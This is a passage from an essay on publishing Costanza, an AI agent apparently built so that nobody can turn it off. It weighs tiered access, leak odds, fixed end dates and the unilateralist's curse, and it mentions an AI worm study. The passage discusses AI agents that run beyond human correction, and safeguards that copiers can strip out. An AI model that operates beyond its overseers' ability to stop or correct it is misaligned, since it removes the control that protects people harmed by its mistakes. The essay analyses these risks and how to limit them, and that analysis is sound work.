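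Russell could have used a similar arrangement in principle. Everyone could have read the whitepaper and watched the live agent, while cloud companies, exchanges and researchers applied for the code. But donors would have had to trust someone else's assurance that the money was going to charity. Anyone can also inspect a contract on a public blockchain, so he could have restricted only the parts that run elsewhere. And there is no equivalent of IBBIS for AI agent infrastructure, so he would have had to persuade some organisation to take on the work.

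People with access can also leak the material. Suppose 50 people have the code, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

Tiered access is safest when the access list is short, but a short list leaves out many defenders. Tiered access can still be worthwhile even if the code eventually leaks, because defenders get a head start. The head start helps them less with Costanza than it did with the screening software, whose makers could use the time to improve it.

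### Agents that end on a set date

Russell's code is impossible to recall because other people have downloaded it, and so is his live agent, but only because he designed it that way. Air and colleagues ended their experiment while the last copy was still working, and the other two groups kept theirs on private networks.

A maker who wants to give up control can still set an end date beforehand, as TEE_HEE's makers did by having its enclave release the account after seven days. Costanza could have run for a year and then given its remaining money to charity. Russell would have been just as unable to turn it off during that year, so it would have demonstrated the same thing. It would then have ended without anyone having to hold a key or decide to stop it.

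An end date matters more the longer an agent might otherwise last. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each month of starting to do something harmful that nobody can correct. Over one year, the chance of this happening is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

and over ten years it is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70.1%

In the first year, observers would probably learn most of what they could about whether strangers will host the agent and how people try to manipulate it. Only a very long experiment could show whether such an agent can last for decades.

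A fixed end date is a crude safeguard, because it does nothing if the agent goes wrong before then, and it shuts down an agent that is doing good. The benefit would be small for Costanza, since the running copy can do little worse than make bad donations.

The end date might do more good in other people's copies of the code. Anyone can delete it, as they can delete Russell's list of permitted actions, but careless people often leave code as they find it. One criminal who adapted Hidden Tear left in its test-folder safeguard. Amateurs gain the most from Russell's code, so an end date could prevent accidents if some of them forgot to remove it, though it wouldn't stop a competent attacker.

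### The most optimistic person decides

Russell needed nobody's agreement to publish Costanza, and other people could have published something similar. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations like this, in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. They assumed that each person wants what is best for the public and takes the step if he or she expects it to do more good than harm.

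Everyone's estimate of the step's value is slightly wrong. Some people are too pessimistic, but their caution has no effect because it takes only one sufficiently optimistic person to go ahead. Harmful steps therefore happen more often than they would if one typical member of the group decided for everybody. This is the unilateralist's curse, which the horsepox paper illustrated. Bostrom and colleagues named it after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner has offered more than anyone else thought the item was worth and may well have paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also starts from the winner's curse.

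Suppose that 20 people could each release a piece of code, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each of them independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Even if each person is right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one person in the group makes the mistake is about 23% with five people and about 92% with 50.

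In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error. The chance of a mistake depends on how harmful the step is compared with a typical error. If the harm equals one typical error (one standard deviation), a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does so is about half. Extremely harmful steps are less of a problem because almost everyone recognises them.

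The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but programmers who read the same forums probably make many of the same mistakes. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would be 5%, so the true figure for a group like this is between 5% and 64%.

The curse doesn't prove that Russell was wrong, because the same process almost guarantees that somebody will release something useful. It does mean that his decision to publish is weak evidence that publishing was wise. Imagine 100 projects, half of them worth releasing, each in the hands of 20 people who judge correctly 95% of the time. Somebody will release essentially all of the 50 good ones and about 32 of the 50 bad ones. The share of released projects that deserved it is

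50 ÷ (50 + 32) ≈ 61%

If only one person could release each project, the figure would be 95%.

### How a developer could allow for this

One remedy is to require more than a slight apparent benefit before releasing something. Before acting, a person can ask how good the idea would look if everyone else who could do it had considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four people could act, each should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least about as large as the typical error in such estimates. In the example with 20 people, each would have to cut their own chance of a mistake from 5% to about 0.26% to bring the group's chance down to 5%.

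*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that the unilateralist's curse is much weaker for someone who fully allows for being the most optimistic person in the group. That is true, but making this allowance requires a guess at how many other people could act. Russell had no way to count the programmers who could have built Costanza, or to know how many had considered it and decided against it. Most had probably never thought of it, in which case their not building it gave him no evidence about whether it was a good idea.

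Asking other people is simpler. Suppose a developer consults two others whose judgement is as good as his own and independent of it, and all three accept a majority vote. The chance that at least two of them are wrong is

(3 × 0.05² × 0.95) + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

compared with 5% if he decides alone. It needs no committee or government department, only two people he can trust to keep quiet. They must be willing to disagree with him, though, and the friends of someone who builds unstoppable agents may be rather keen on them too.

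Consulting more people is harder, because they can't judge a release without learning something about it. If the idea itself is dangerous, asking 20 people about it spreads it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person who can't safely ask should imagine a vote among everyone able to take the step, and go ahead only if a majority would approve.

An imaginary vote among the people able to build something like Costanza might well have supported Russell, because they mostly come from a field where publishing code is normal. The makers of Automaton, for example, published theirs. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that such a group may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never learned how to do it. They mention including everyone the step would affect. For Costanza, that would mean including not only people who enjoy building agents but also the potential victims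 of a harmful copy, who might be less enthusiastic.

### The case against asking permission

A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has mostly turned out well in the past. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that following their advice might not have made the past any better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, he would not have leaked them.

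Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's mistake was especially serious because nobody could undo it, and Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is worse for irreversible steps.

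They also argue that acting alone did more good when people were too deferential to authority, and that science now rewards originality. Software developers have even less to hold them back, since a programmer who posts an unusual project usually gets some praise and seldom has to ask anyone first. The curse is therefore probably stronger for releases like Costanza than it was for Ellsberg, who faced prosecution.

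A stronger objection is that reviewers make mistakes too, and tend to err by blocking too much. If any one of 20 reviewers can block a release that would do good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that somebody blocks it is again about 64%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Reviewers also have a personal reason to refuse. They will be blamed if they approve something that later hurts people, but hardly anyone will notice if they block a useful warning.

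Majority voting prevents one reviewer from blocking publication, but it doesn't remove the fear of blame. Coordinated disclosure helps with that by setting deadlines, so a company can't keep a flaw secret forever by doing nothing. A review of something like Costanza could also have a deadline, with publication going ahead after a few months unless most of the reviewers objected. This would have delayed Russell's warning by a few months, which seems a minor drawback given how few people have noticed the warning since.

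Secrecy can also favour those who already have power. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They accepted that publishing it might help more countries build the bomb.

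Private disclosure to a government raises a similar worry. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, the researchers shared their findings with national security and defence bodies before the public heard about them. Those bodies may be the right ones to organise a defence, but a military might also want to use such a worm itself. The redactions would then keep the method from ordinary criminals and independent researchers while leaving a state better informed than everyone else.

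Restricted access has also divided companies, since those left out face the same attackers without the same help. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 40 organisations, which could then find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers did. On the day the Toronto paper came out, the company announced that it would add 150 more. David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told the Times that the answer was ultimately "broader distribution".

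Lie's argument is strong for Mythos because people can use Mythos to repair their own software. It is much weaker for Costanza, since a hospital that downloads Russell's code can't use it to protect itself from a harmful copy. The argument about public scrutiny applies better to Costanza, because people outside governments and large companies should have a say in whether anyone may launch an agent that nobody can stop. But they can debate that without the code, as they could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb.
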